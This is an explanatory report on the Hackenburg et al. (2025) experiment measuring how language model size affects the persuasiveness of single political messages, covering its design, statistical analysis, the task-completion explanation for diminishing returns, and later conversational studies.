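# Model size and political persuasion: the diminishing returns found by Hackenburg et al. (2025)

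## The question and the experiment

Larger language models write more persuasive political messages than smaller ones, but the advantage shrinks as the models grow. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found this in an experiment with 24 models and 25,982 US adults, reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The best models of early 2024 were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

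A language model is a program that produces text. Its size usually means its parameter count, the number of values set during training. Model names often include the count, as in Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Developers had made models better at many tasks by making them larger, and the researchers wanted to know whether larger models would also be better at political persuasion.

The six authors worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the London School of Economics, Bocconi University and the non-profit Meedan. They collected their data between 9 April and 17 May 2024, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute partly funded the work. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results as a preprint. *PNAS* published the final version on 7 March 2025, without the word "law"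 in the title.

### Why the question was open

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence, as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of the 1,345 they asked about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 79% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

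General findings about scaling did not settle how model size affects persuasion. Larger models predict text more accurately, and this improvement is fairly regular, but gains on particular tasks can be slow, and on a few tasks performance gets worse before it gets better. Persuasion is also harder to test than mathematics because it requires human participants rather than just an answer key, and many participants if the differences between models are small.

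*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came closest to measuring how model size affects persuasion. It appeared on 9 April 2024, the same day that the Oxford team began collecting data. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. Among the five Claude models tested, each newer generation was more persuasive than the one before, and Anthropic reported that larger and more capable models were generally more persuasive. But the company gave no parameter counts, and a new generation also tends to differ from the last in its training text and tuning, so the trend could have come from any of these differences. Anthropic also tried using models in place of human raters, but the models' scores did not match people's judgments well.

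Another experiment suggested that untailored messages were worth studying. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages, some tailored to the reader's age, politics and other attributes. The untailored messages moved opinion by 6.20 points on average and the correctly tailored ones by 4.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4's persuasiveness in that setting did not depend on knowing the reader. The 2025 study therefore used static messages, which are fixed texts that a person reads once with no chance to reply, such as campaign emails, social media posts and pamphlets.

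### Choosing and tuning the models

Hackenburg and colleagues took 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further, from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest 72 billion. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, in most cases with a similar design and similar training text. Two Pythia models therefore differ in little except size, which is what a test of size needs. (The team also tried the quantity of training text as a measure of scale, and found that it predicted persuasiveness far less well than parameter count did.)

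All 22 were base models, which have learned to continue a piece of text but do not reliably follow a user's requests. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model further on example requests paired with good answers. *KaSA* (2024), a paper on tuning methods, includes a typical example from a well-known collection called Alpaca, a request to create a classification task by clustering a list of items: apples, oranges, bananas, strawberries and pineapples. Hackenburg's team used a version of this collection with answers by GPT-4. The full set has 52,002 examples, according to *FANNO* (2024), a paper on generating such data. The team filtered out refusals and answers that mentioned being an AI, then trained every open-weight model on 10,000 examples, three times through. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small number of new adjustable values to a model and trains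 only those.

The team tuned every model on the same 10,000 examples, which made it much less likely that differences in tuning would be mistaken for effects of size. Developers tune their finished products in different ways and often do not disclose how. A company might put more work into tuning its largest model, and anyone comparing the finished products would then credit size with the benefit of tuning. The examples covered general tasks, and the team did not try to train any model to persuade.

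The researchers chose the tuning examples after a pilot with 2,325 participants, which compared four tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. They had tuned three of these on 10,000 examples each from different public collections (OpenOrca, ShareGPT and GPT-4 Alpaca), and Meta, the model's developer, had tuned the fourth. The pilot found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the versions. They chose GPT-4 Alpaca because the model tuned on it wrote messages closest to 200 words. The result suggests that a small public dataset can stand in for a company's own tuning, at least for this task. But it is not strong evidence that the four versions were equally persuasive, because each had at most about 580 readers, few enough to miss a modest difference. The pilot also tested only 7B models, so it leaves open whether 10,000 examples bring out as much of a 70B model's ability.

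GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the two frontier models (the most capable of their time), did not get the same tuning as the other models. Their developers kept the parameters private, so the team used both models with the tuning OpenAI and Anthropic had given them. Their sizes were also unknown, and the team assumed 300 billion parameters for each in the main analysis. The controlled comparison therefore stops at 72 billion parameters, and everything above that depends on two models of uncertain size and different tuning.

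Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the companies had tuned their models to be less persuasive, which would make the returns to size look smaller than they are. They thought this unlikely, because such tuning would probably damage creative writing and argument in general. A company worried about political persuasion would more plausibly train its model to refuse, and both models complied with every request. This is a reasonable argument against refusals, but a weaker one against the possibility that tuning had left the models willing to argue only mildly. Extensive commercial tuning may also have made the two models better writers than their size alone would have, which could make the returns to size look larger than they are.

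### Ten issues and 720 messages

Each model wrote three messages on each of ten political stances, or 30 messages per model and 720 in total. One prompt asked for a persuasive case for the stance, about 200 words long, and nothing else. The other two prompts were much the same instruction in different words, included because small changes in wording can alter what a model writes.

The stances included requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), abolishing the electoral college, and *not* banning solitary confinement for juveniles in prison. Some leaned left and some right. All ten came from an earlier study of persuasion by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, and the team used its data to pick issues on which short messages had measurably changed minds. The team also avoided issues on which Democrats or Republicans already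 sat near one end of the scale, since people who fully agree with a stance cannot be moved further towards it. Hackenburg and Margetts had run into this problem with renewable energy, where support was already very high and none of GPT-4's messages had a detectable effect.

Picking persuadable issues makes the test more sensitive to differences between models. It probably also makes the effects larger than they would be on issues where views are more fixed.

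The smallest model, Pythia-70M, often produced incoherent or off-topic messages. The team kept these in the experiment and later scored every message on whether it had done the task at all.

### Who read what

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were adult US citizens with English as their first language. They gave their age, gender, education, party and ideology, answered three questions on political knowledge, and had to pass an attention check. A series of random draws then determined what each person would see.

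Each participant was randomly assigned one of the ten issues. A second random draw assigned 75% of participants to read a message from a language model, 5% to read a human-written message and 20% to a control group that read nothing. People in the AI group then had an equal chance of being assigned to each of four model-size bins. Within a bin, every model was equally likely to be chosen, as was each of that model's three messages on the issue.

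Everyone, including the control group, then answered four questions about their support for the stance on a scale from 0 to 100. A model's persuasive effect is the average support among its readers minus the average in the control group. If the control group averages 50 and a model's readers average 56, the effect is 6 points.

Participants gave their opinion only once, whereas Anthropic had asked before and after the argument. Anthropic warned that people might stick close to their first rating, which would hide some of the effect. Asking once avoids this problem, but the team could not know what each reader thought beforehand, so it relied on random assignment to make the groups alike on average. It also adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge to make the estimates more precise.

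The assignment probabilities give a rough estimate of how many people read each model's messages. Three quarters of 25,982 is about 19,500, or about 4,870 per bin. The reader numbers below are this report's own arithmetic, not figures the study reported.

| Size bin | Parameter count | Models | Readers per model (own arithmetic) | Readers per message (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70M to 7B | 14 | about 350 | about 12 |
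| Medium | 9B to 40B | 6 | about 810 | about 27 |
| Large | 69B to 72B | 2 | about 2,400 | about 81 |
| Extra-large | unknown (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus) | 2 | about 2,400 | about 81 |

The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues reports that eight people dropped out after being assigned to Pythia-70M. They made up 2.17% of its group, which implies a group of about 370 people. Overall dropout was 0.52%, too low to distort the results much.

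Half of the people in the AI group read a message from one of just four models. This gives good estimates at the top of the size range, where there were few models to test. But the estimate for any single small model is more than twice as uncertain as the estimate for a frontier model, counting only the variation between readers. A ranking of individual 7B models would therefore not mean much, though the trend across all the small models is more reliable.

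### The human benchmark and the sample

About 1,300 participants (again by this report's own arithmetic) read a human-written message. The ten messages, one per issue, came from the same study as the stances, *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), which had tested 48 messages on 24 issues. That study surveyed more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters in September 2021, according to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023). One of its messages, against waterboarding, an issue outside the final ten, cited a 2014 Senate report to support the claim that the technique rarely produces reliable intelligence, and ended with an appeal to American values.

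This benchmark is fairly demanding in one respect, because the human messages had already worked on an earlier sample, while the models' messages were not selected at all. But the human messages were written by researchers, not campaign professionals. When the 2025 study describes a model as being as persuasive as humans, it is comparing the model's messages with ten good messages written for research. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) collected messages from professional political consultants for a separate experiment with GPT-4.

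The sample skewed liberal, Democratic and female. Hackenburg and colleagues needed so many participants that a nationally representative sample was not feasible. They argue that if these groups are easier to persuade, the measured effect of every message would most likely be too high, which would not necessarily change the shape of the curve relating model size to persuasion. They also cite research in which experiments on convenience samples like this one gave similar results to experiments on representative samples.

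The reply works if the skew affects every model in the same way. If the overrepresented groups were quicker to dismiss badly written text, the measured gap between small and large models would be too wide, and the shape of the curve would change. Some evidence suggests that partisan differences in persuasion are small. *Endorsements vs. information*, a set of experiments on COVID-19 messages, found that information about vaccines raised people's intention to get vaccinated by similar amounts among strong Republicans and strong Democrats. But those experiments did not vary how well the messages were written, so they cannot rule out that the groups respond differently to bad writing.

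## How persuasiveness rose with model size

Among the 24 models, a tenfold increase in parameter count was associated with an increase of about 2.9 points in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated this relationship in two steps, following a preregistered plan.

### From 720 messages to one slope

The researchers first estimated the persuasive effect of each message by comparing its readers with the control group for the same issue. This gave 720 estimates for the AI messages, most of them very noisy. The team's published fit statistics imply that people's answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 30 points on the 0 to 100 scale. A message from a small model had only about a dozen readers, so its estimate could easily be wrong by 10 points.

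The second step combined the 720 estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis. This method gives more weight to the more precise estimates, and it allows for real differences between messages as well as chance ones. The team used it to fit a straight line:

effect = *a* + *b* × ln(*N*)

Here *N* is the parameter count, *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by 1 each time *N* is multiplied by about 2.72. In the analysis, the average effect could also vary between issues, models and messages for reasons other than size, and the slope could vary between issues.

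All 72 AI messages on an issue shared one control group of roughly 520 people. If that group was unusually favourable to the stance, all 72 messages would look weaker than they were. The team therefore designed the meta-analysis to account for the shared control group instead of treating the 72 estimates as independent.

The average persuasive effect was 5.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in ln(*N*), where *N* is the number of parameters, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.87. That is about 0.9 points for each doubling of size, or 2.9 points for each tenfold increase (interval 1.5 to 4.3). Going from 7B to 14B therefore adds about as much as going from 150B to 300B, although the first takes 7 billion more parameters and the second takes 150 billion.

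It is less clear which model size the 5.77 belongs to. Hackenburg and colleagues describe it as the effect of a model of average size in their sample, 37.9B, which is the mean of the 24 sizes with both frontier models counted as 300B. But they also wrote that they centred the logarithm of size, meaning they subtracted its average, and the average logarithm corresponds to a model of only about 6.2B. If the 5.77 belongs to a 6.2B model, the whole line sits about 2.3 points higher than the paper's description suggests. The slope is the same either way, so differences between sizes are safer to use than the predicted effect at any one size.

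Even after allowing for size, issue and model, the persuasive effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points, which is more than the gain from a tenfold increase in size. Models of the same size differed much less, with a standard deviation of 0.98 points. Someone who could tell which of two drafts from the same model was more persuasive could therefore gain more by choosing it than by switching to a model ten times larger.

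### Were the frontier models "barely" better?

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that frontier models were "barely more persuasive" than models at least ten times smaller. They changed this to "only slightly more persuasive" in the published abstract but kept "barely" in the introduction and discussion.

Hackenburg et al. compared every other model with Claude 3 Opus, the frontier model with the higher estimated effect. They found that Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B were about as persuasive as the frontier models, and neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B.

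Claude 3 Opus may still be more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, even though the difference between them was not statistically significant. Qwen1.5-7B had only about 350 readers, against about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. Given how widely people's answers varied, a rough calculation puts the margin of error on the difference at about 3 points either way. If Claude 3 Opus were truly 3 points more persuasive, a comparison of this size would miss the difference about half the time. Qwen1.5-7B also stood out from a group of 14 small models, so its result was probably due partly to chance.

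The fitted line gives a much larger gap than the direct comparisons do. It rises by about 4.7 points between 7B and 300B, or by 2.4 to 7.0 points using the ends of the slope's interval. The average effect was 5.77 points, so "barely" is a poor description of a 4.7-point gap. The line may exaggerate the frontier models' lead because it has to fit the very small models too. If the true curve flattens near the top, "slightly" is defensible, but the direct comparisons are too imprecise to establish that by themselves.

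The comparison with people came out similarly: no model was significantly more persuasive than the ten human-written messages.

### Differences between issues

The effect varied a good deal around the average, depending on the issue. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that messages about affirmative action had a fairly small effect and larger models added little, while messages about privatising veterans' healthcare had a much larger effect that kept rising more with model size.

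The slope averaged 1.26 across issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If slopes follow a bell curve, about two thirds of similar issues would gain between 0.9 and 4.9 points from a tenfold increase in model size. A campaign that switched from a given model to a larger one could therefore see a much bigger gain on one issue than on another.

The team offered two explanations for this. Returns to size may diminish faster on some issues than on others. Or larger models may improve persuasion by a similar *proportion* on every issue, which produces a bigger gain in points where people are easier to persuade. In their example, doubling a model's size might add 1 point on an issue with large effects and 0.5 on an issue with small ones, and both could be the same relative improvement. The second explanation predicts steeper slopes on issues with larger average effects. The estimated correlation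 between slope and average effect was 0.35, which fits that prediction, but with only ten issues the interval ran from −0.43 to 0.86, too wide to tell which explanation is right.

### Checks on the line

Hackenburg and colleagues ran several checks to see whether something other than size had produced the slope.

Model family could have confounded the effect of size, because Pythia supplied three of the four models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and none above 12 billion. If Pythia models wrote worse messages for some other reason, such as their training text, that weakness could have looked like an effect of size. The team added a term for family, which removes average differences between families, and the main result held.

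Pythia-70M, the smallest model, could have skewed the result. Readers were much more likely to identify its messages as written by AI, and one very bad model at the low end of the size range can tilt the whole fitted line. The result also held without Pythia-70M, but that check kept the other, less extreme small Pythia models.

The assumed size of the two frontier models was harder to check. The team regarded 300B parameters as a conservative lower bound and got similar results when they repeated the main analysis with sizes up to and beyond 1 trillion. Unconfirmed reports had put GPT-4 at about 1.7 trillion. Larger assumed sizes make the diminishing returns look sharper, since the same persuasive effect takes more parameters to achieve, so 300B is a cautious choice only if the true sizes are at least that large. The study also counts *active* parameters, the ones a model uses on a given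 piece of text. In some models these are only a fraction of the total, so a reported total may not be the right number to plot.

Finally, the team tested whether a curve that levels off or steepens would fit better than a straight line, by adding squared and cubed terms for the logarithm of model size. Neither term significantly improved the predictions.

### Five possible curves

A log-linear curve has no upper limit. It flattens on an ordinary graph, but every tenfold increase in model size still adds 2.9 points. A positive slope therefore cannot show that persuasion is approaching a ceiling; the data would have to favour a curve that levels off.

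In an exploratory analysis outside their registered plan, the team compared five curves, this time fitting them directly to individual people's answers. One, the log-logistic curve, is S-shaped on a logarithmic size axis and levels off towards a limit. The others were an ordinary logistic curve, the log-linear curve, a power law (in which the outcome is proportional to size raised to a fixed power) and a saturating growth curve.

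Hackenburg et al. compared the curves mainly by using information criteria and cross-validation. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how closely a curve fits the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable constant, since a more flexible curve will always fit somewhat better. The related BIC has a heavier penalty. Lower scores are better on both, and only the differences between curves are meaningful. For cross-validation, the team left out one language model at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and measured the error in its prediction for the missing model.

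| Curve | Has an upper limit | AIC above the best | BIC above the best | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.85 | 2.85 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | No | 9.43 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11.33 | 3.45 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.43 | 87.55 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve had the best AIC, and its lead of 9.43 over the log-linear curve is substantial by a common rule of thumb. On BIC its lead is very small, at 1.54. In cross-validation the two curves differ by only 0.07, and the plain logistic curve does slightly better than both. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the improvement over some of the other curves as "not dramatic".

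The AIC lead probably also overstates the evidence. The calculation treats about 19,500 readers as independent evidence about the curve's shape, but they read messages from only 24 models. If one model happened to write unusually good messages, all of its readers would pull the curve in the same direction. Cross-validation by model is a better guide here, and the leading curves perform almost equally well on it. The meta-analysis, which allows for differences between models and messages, found no significant bend.

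When the team assumed that the frontier models had 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion, the two logistic curves fit better by a wider margin, with AIC differences of 15 to 25. This is as expected, since the larger assumption moves the two rightmost points further right but leaves them at the same height. A levelling curve therefore fits better under either assumption, but how much better depends on model sizes that nobody outside the companies could check.

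### What the curves predict for larger models

Curves that differ only slightly in fit give very different forecasts. Hackenburg and colleagues extended the log-logistic curve beyond 300 billion parameters and found that a model with 3 trillion would be less than 1 point more persuasive, while one with 30 trillion would gain 1.25 points. Extending a power law instead gave a gain of perhaps as much as 5 points. They noted that the difference between 1 point and 5 can be highly consequential in politics.

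Hackenburg et al.'s own main result also implies a large gain. The log-linear curve rises 2.9 points per tenfold increase in model size, which adds 2.9 points at 3 trillion parameters and 5.8 at 30 trillion. These figures use the slope from the meta-analysis, so they are not strictly comparable with the other two forecasts. The registered analysis therefore implies that scaling would add several more points of persuasion, while the exploratory one implies about one. The forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve, and the data do not clearly favor one. The effect cannot keep rising forever on a scale that stops at 100, but its current average of 5.77 points leaves plenty of room before that limit matters.

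Bocconi University, where Paul Röttger worked, reported in its summary of the study that models with "3 trillion or more" parameters might gain less than 1 point, and suggested that the study had found a ceiling people could prepare for. The summary left out the higher forecast of 1.25 points for 30 trillion parameters and the curves that have no ceiling.

Hackenburg's team fitted a log-linear curve, which is a straight line when only the model size axis is logarithmic. A rising line of this kind always means diminishing returns, so the choice of curve built them into the main analysis from the start. The phrase "diminishing returns" has caused some confusion. In *Scaling Laws Meet Persuasion* (2025), an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors about the study, the economist Andrey Fradkin first said that scaling laws show diminishing returns by definition. The economist Seth Benzell objected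 that a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes does not settle the question, and Fradkin agreed. Such a line is a power law, and its returns diminish only if the power is below 1. Fradkin's first answer was still right for the study's log-linear curve.

The data still support the choice. If every added parameter increased persuasiveness by the same amount, about three quarters of the rise between 70M and 300B parameters would occur between 72B and 300B. That is hard to reconcile with 7B and 13B models being about as persuasive as the frontier models.

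But diminishing returns are common in AI, and they have not stopped progress elsewhere. In *The Scaling Paradox*, Forethought (2025) examined OpenAI's 2020 results on how well models predict text. Halving the models' error took about a million times more computation, yet developers kept finding the resources to scale up, and the models became much more useful. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, similarly argues that progress has stayed economically meaningful despite diminishing returns. A short note titled *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* proposes reserving the phrase "diminishing returns" for results that fall below the known power laws. That stricter test could not be applied here because persuasion had no established scaling law.

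The log-linear curve relating model size to persuasiveness has no plateau, and even the log-logistic curve is still rising slightly at 300B parameters. Contrary to the written summary of the Justified Posteriors episode, the study did not find that persuasive power plateaus at around 70B. The models of about that size were the largest whose size the researchers knew.

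## Task completion and the argument for a ceiling

A forecast for future models depends on why larger models persuade more, which the slope alone does not explain. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues called this missing explanation "a key barrier" to accepting that a ceiling might be near. If larger models persuaded more because they used more emotional rhetoric or gave readers more information, future models might do more of both and become more persuasive. But if larger models only made fewer basic mistakes, the improvement would stop once they made none.

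### Six features of the messages

The team scored the messages on six features. The first five were length in words, vocabulary variety (the number of different words divided by the total), readability (a standard score based on word and sentence length), and the proportions of moral and of emotional language. Each was plausibly linked to persuasion. Longer messages, for example, might give readers more new information or make them think harder about the issue.

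The sixth feature was task completion. Each message earned one point for every criterion it met:

- **Legibility:** the message mostly uses correct spelling, punctuation and grammar.
- **On topic:** the message is mostly about the assigned issue.
- **Correct side:** the message mostly argues for the assigned stance.

A message could therefore score from 0 to 3. If a message was supposed to oppose a ban on solitary confinement for juveniles, a well-written essay condemning the practice would score 2, because it is legible and on topic but argues the wrong side. Gibberish would score 0.

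Two authors independently rated a sample of 200 messages. They agreed on 581 of 600 ratings (96.8%), and a third author settled the rest. GPT-4's ratings of the same messages matched the human ratings 96% of the time, so the team used GPT-4 to score all 720 AI messages and the ten human ones.

GPT-4 agreed with human raters less often about which side a message took (91.5%, or all but about 17 of the 200 messages) than about legibility (97%) or topic (99.5%). High agreement is also easy to reach when most messages pass. If 90% of messages met a criterion, a rater who passed every message without reading it would agree with the humans 90% of the time. GPT-4's scores are good enough to separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds, but small differences between models near the top could be scoring errors.

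### What predicted persuasiveness

Task completion was the only one of the six features that significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that models with an average task completion score of 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect, and that the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and both frontier models reached the maximum.

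The team then added the task completion score to the main meta-analysis. This tests whether a larger model is still more persuasive than a smaller one that completes the task equally well. The effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, but task completion remained a significant predictor. We would expect this result if task completion were a mediator, meaning that larger models are more persuasive because they complete the task better.

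An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose half of a small model's messages fail the task and have no effect, while the other half move readers by 8 points. The model's average effect is 4 points. A larger model completes the task every time, but its messages are no better than the small model's successful ones. Its average is 8, twice as high. An even larger model cannot gain anything more this way because there are no failures left to fix. As a formula:

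average effect = *p* × *q*

Here *p* is the share of messages that complete the task and *q* is the average effect of those messages. In the example, *p* rises from 0.5 to 1 while *q* stays at 8. Once *p* reaches 1, a model can become more persuasive only by raising *q*.

The non-significant results for the other five features are weaker evidence. With only 24 models, the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship. The prompts asked for about 200 words, which left little room for length to vary, so the experiment barely tested whether longer messages persuade more. Counting emotional words does not measure how well a writer uses them. The team also did not count factual claims, which *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later linked to persuasiveness in conversations.

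### The ceiling argument, premise by premise

Together with the curve from the main analysis, these results suggest an argument for a persuasion ceiling, a level beyond which larger models would add little or nothing:

1. The returns to model size diminish.
2. Larger models are more persuasive largely because they complete the task more reliably.
3. Frontier models already complete the task perfectly.
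4. So even larger models will add little persuasive effect.

The first premise is well supported, but it does not imply a ceiling, since the log-linear curve has diminishing returns and no upper limit. The third premise is true by the team's measure. Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim that size affects persuasion through task completion, which in the formula means that larger models have a higher *p* and much the same *q*.

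The claim is surely right about the smallest models, since a message that makes no sense is unlikely to change a reader's mind. But the ceiling argument is about the largest models, which all write competently, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

The argument also assumes that future models will not be persuasive in ways the 24 tested models were not. Even if task completion explains the differences in persuasiveness among the tested models, it may not explain how future models differ from them.

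### Does size work through task completion?

The researchers randomly assigned people to messages, but they could not randomly assign sizes or task completion scores to models. Models that differ in size and task completion may also differ in other ways, such as their training text. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis, so choices made after seeing the data could more easily have affected the result.

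Methodologists are wary of adjusting for a possible mediator. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) concluded that identifying mediators is far harder than earlier research had suggested, even with experiments. In *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, Bullock and Green (2021) wrote that statisticians had criticised the usual regression method for decades because its assumptions are implausible. Hackenburg's team cited both papers.

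The simplest problem is that task completion may be a proxy for skills the team did not measure. A model that reliably stays on topic may also choose better evidence and order its points more convincingly. The estimated effect of task completion would then include the effects of these other skills. This matters for the forecast because a model could keep getting better at choosing evidence long after it had stopped making basic mistakes.

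The results for low-scoring models hint that this may have happened. A model could average 2 if a third of its messages were gibberish that scored 0 and the rest scored 3. If its successful messages were as persuasive as other models', it should keep about two thirds of the usual persuasive effect, but the estimated effect at an average of 2 was zero. Perhaps nearly every message had some fault, or messages arguing for the wrong side cancelled out the good ones. Even the messages that passed may have been weak, in which case the score partly reflects general writing ability. The estimate is rough, since probably only a few models scored that low.

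A less obvious problem can make the effect of size look too small. *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) illustrates it with two calculus students, Alexa and Siri. Alexa's class has weekly quizzes, which make students study more, but Siri studies just as many hours without them. Siri probably loves maths, which may improve Siri's grade in other ways. Comparing students who study the same number of hours therefore makes the quizzes look less useful than they are. In Simonsohn's simulated data, a variable that mediated none of the effect appeared to mediate all of it.

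The same could happen with language models. Suppose a 1B model and a 7B model have equal task completion scores. The 1B model has done well for its size, perhaps because its developer used better training text, which might also have improved its arguments. If the two models are equally persuasive, the extra 6 billion parameters may still have made the 7B model more persuasive than it would otherwise have been.

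The non-significant effect does not establish a gain from model size, but it does not rule one out either. The original slope had a margin of error of about 1.4 points per tenfold increase in size. If the adjusted slope were exactly zero with the same margin, the data would still be compatible with a true gain of 1.4 points, about half the original estimate. At that rate, going from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters would add 2.8 points, more than twice the 1.25 points that the log-logistic curve predicts.

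Even a perfect mediation analysis would be limited by the team's three criteria, which measure basic competence but not differences in quality among competent messages. Frontier models have reached the top score of 3, but an argument against the electoral college can score 3 by repeating a slogan in correct English. An argument that anticipates the reader's main objection and answers it with a good example gets the same score.

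Messages that score 3 could still differ a lot in persuasiveness. Failed messages account for some of the 3.42-point spread between individual messages, but probably not all of it. If a future model could consistently write messages as persuasive as its predecessors' best, it would be more persuasive without any improvement in task completion.

### The authors' reply

Hackenburg and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They wrote that their design does not support strong conclusions about mediation, that task completion might merely be correlated with the true mediator, and that the inference should be "held lightly". They also concluded only that, insofar as task completion is a true mediator, larger models will gain little more *from it*, because frontier models already have the highest possible score.

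That conditional claim is hard to dispute, since a score at its maximum cannot rise. But it is much weaker than the conclusion of the ceiling argument, because it leaves open how much persuasiveness larger models might gain in other ways. Anyone forecasting the effect of scale would need to estimate that gain.

The published paper treats task completion as a second reason to expect diminishing returns, besides the shape of the curve. The two are consistent, because if persuasion depends on completing the task and models approach perfect scores as they grow, the curve should flatten. But both pieces of evidence come from the same 24 models, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two separate experiments would be. If the two frontier models happened to write unusually weak messages for their size, the curve would look too flat, and size would also seem to matter too little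 after adjusting for task completion.

The team published all 720 messages and the survey data, so other researchers could check this more directly by keeping only the messages that score 3 and testing whether those from larger models are still more persuasive. This would show whether *q* rises with model size, though it would not settle whether task completion is a mediator. A clear rise would be evidence against the ceiling, while finding no rise would support it only if the estimate was precise enough to exclude gains of a few points.

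### From "imminent ceiling" to "potential mediator"

The claims became more cautious between the June 2024 preprint and the March 2025 *PNAS* paper, although the main estimates did not change. The table compares the wording in the two versions.

| Subject | Preprint | *PNAS* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | "a log scaling law" | "diminishing returns to scale" |
| Role of task completion | "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models | "a potential mediator" of that advantage |
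| Ceiling | "there is an imminent ceiling" | "we may soon reach an effective ceiling" |
| Effect of scaling further | "will not much increase" persuasiveness | "may not much increase" persuasiveness |

Two of the preprint's headline claims, a log scaling law and a ceiling, are hard to reconcile because a log scaling law has no upper limit. The phrase "effective ceiling" is better, as it can describe gains too small to matter without implying a hard limit. But 2.9 points per tenfold increase in model size is not obviously too small to matter.

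In the preprint's discussion, Hackenburg and colleagues advised readers to treat the mediation claim with caution. However, their list of main findings said that size appeared to increase persuasiveness "only to the extent" that it improved task completion. In the published version, they put the more cautious wording in the abstract, where more people would read it.

Bocconi University also dropped some of the caution in its publicity. The university said that the relationship between size and persuasiveness "disappeared" after the adjustment, and that frontier models had an advantage because they wrote legible, relevant messages more often, not because of "rhetorical magic". The study found only that the relationship was no longer statistically significant, and it had no measure of rhetorical skill beyond simple counts of words and sentences.

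### What the claim covers

Hackenburg and colleagues expected their results to hold when a model writes a single political message, has not been trained specifically to persuade, and has no information about the reader. Their findings also concern models built with the techniques and architectures of the time. A larger model trained in a new way could be more persuasive without contradicting these findings.

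Hackenburg et al. suggested that larger models might have persuasive abilities that don't show in a 200-word message, just as a short, easy exam can't distinguish between good students if they all get full marks. A conversation gives a model more chances to use its knowledge. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a later paper by Hackenburg and others, tested both conversation and persuasion training.

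Within these limits, the task completion explanation makes the largest models seem less worrying and small ones more worrying. If a short message mostly needs to be competent to persuade people, a cheap model can write it. The team warned that building or accessing a persuasive model might cost less than people had assumed, which could allow more groups to run influence campaigns.

Hackenburg et al. also mention a persuasiveness ceiling of approximately 12 points, averaged across issues. They wrote that models trained to persuade could exceed it, and that their findings may be a lower bound on what single AI messages can do.

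The source of the 12 is unclear. The figure may be roughly the effect of the most persuasive models in the experiment. It is probably not the upper limit of the log-logistic curve, because it also appears in the preprint, where the main analysis used a log-linear curve.

Persuasion training could make models of every size more persuasive without changing how persuasiveness depends on size. If training added 5 points to every model's effect, a model that had moved readers by 10 points would move them by 15, and making it larger would add as much as before. AI messages could therefore become more persuasive even if increasing model size soon stopped helping.

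## What later experiments say about the ceiling

After the *PNAS* paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and a larger team studied conversations instead of single messages in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Across three studies, 76,977 UK adults held text conversations, averaging about nine minutes, with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political stances. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The team also trained some models to persuade and gave some models information about the participants.

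### Scale still mattered in conversation

The team measured scale by effective compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. Across 17 models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

As in the earlier experiment, the researchers gave the open-weight models identical post-training, this time on 100,000 examples of general conversation. Among those models the slope was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The largest had 405 billion parameters, up from 72 billion in the earlier controlled comparison. However, the researchers fitted a straight line, and a positive slope over the whole range does not rule out some flattening among the largest models.

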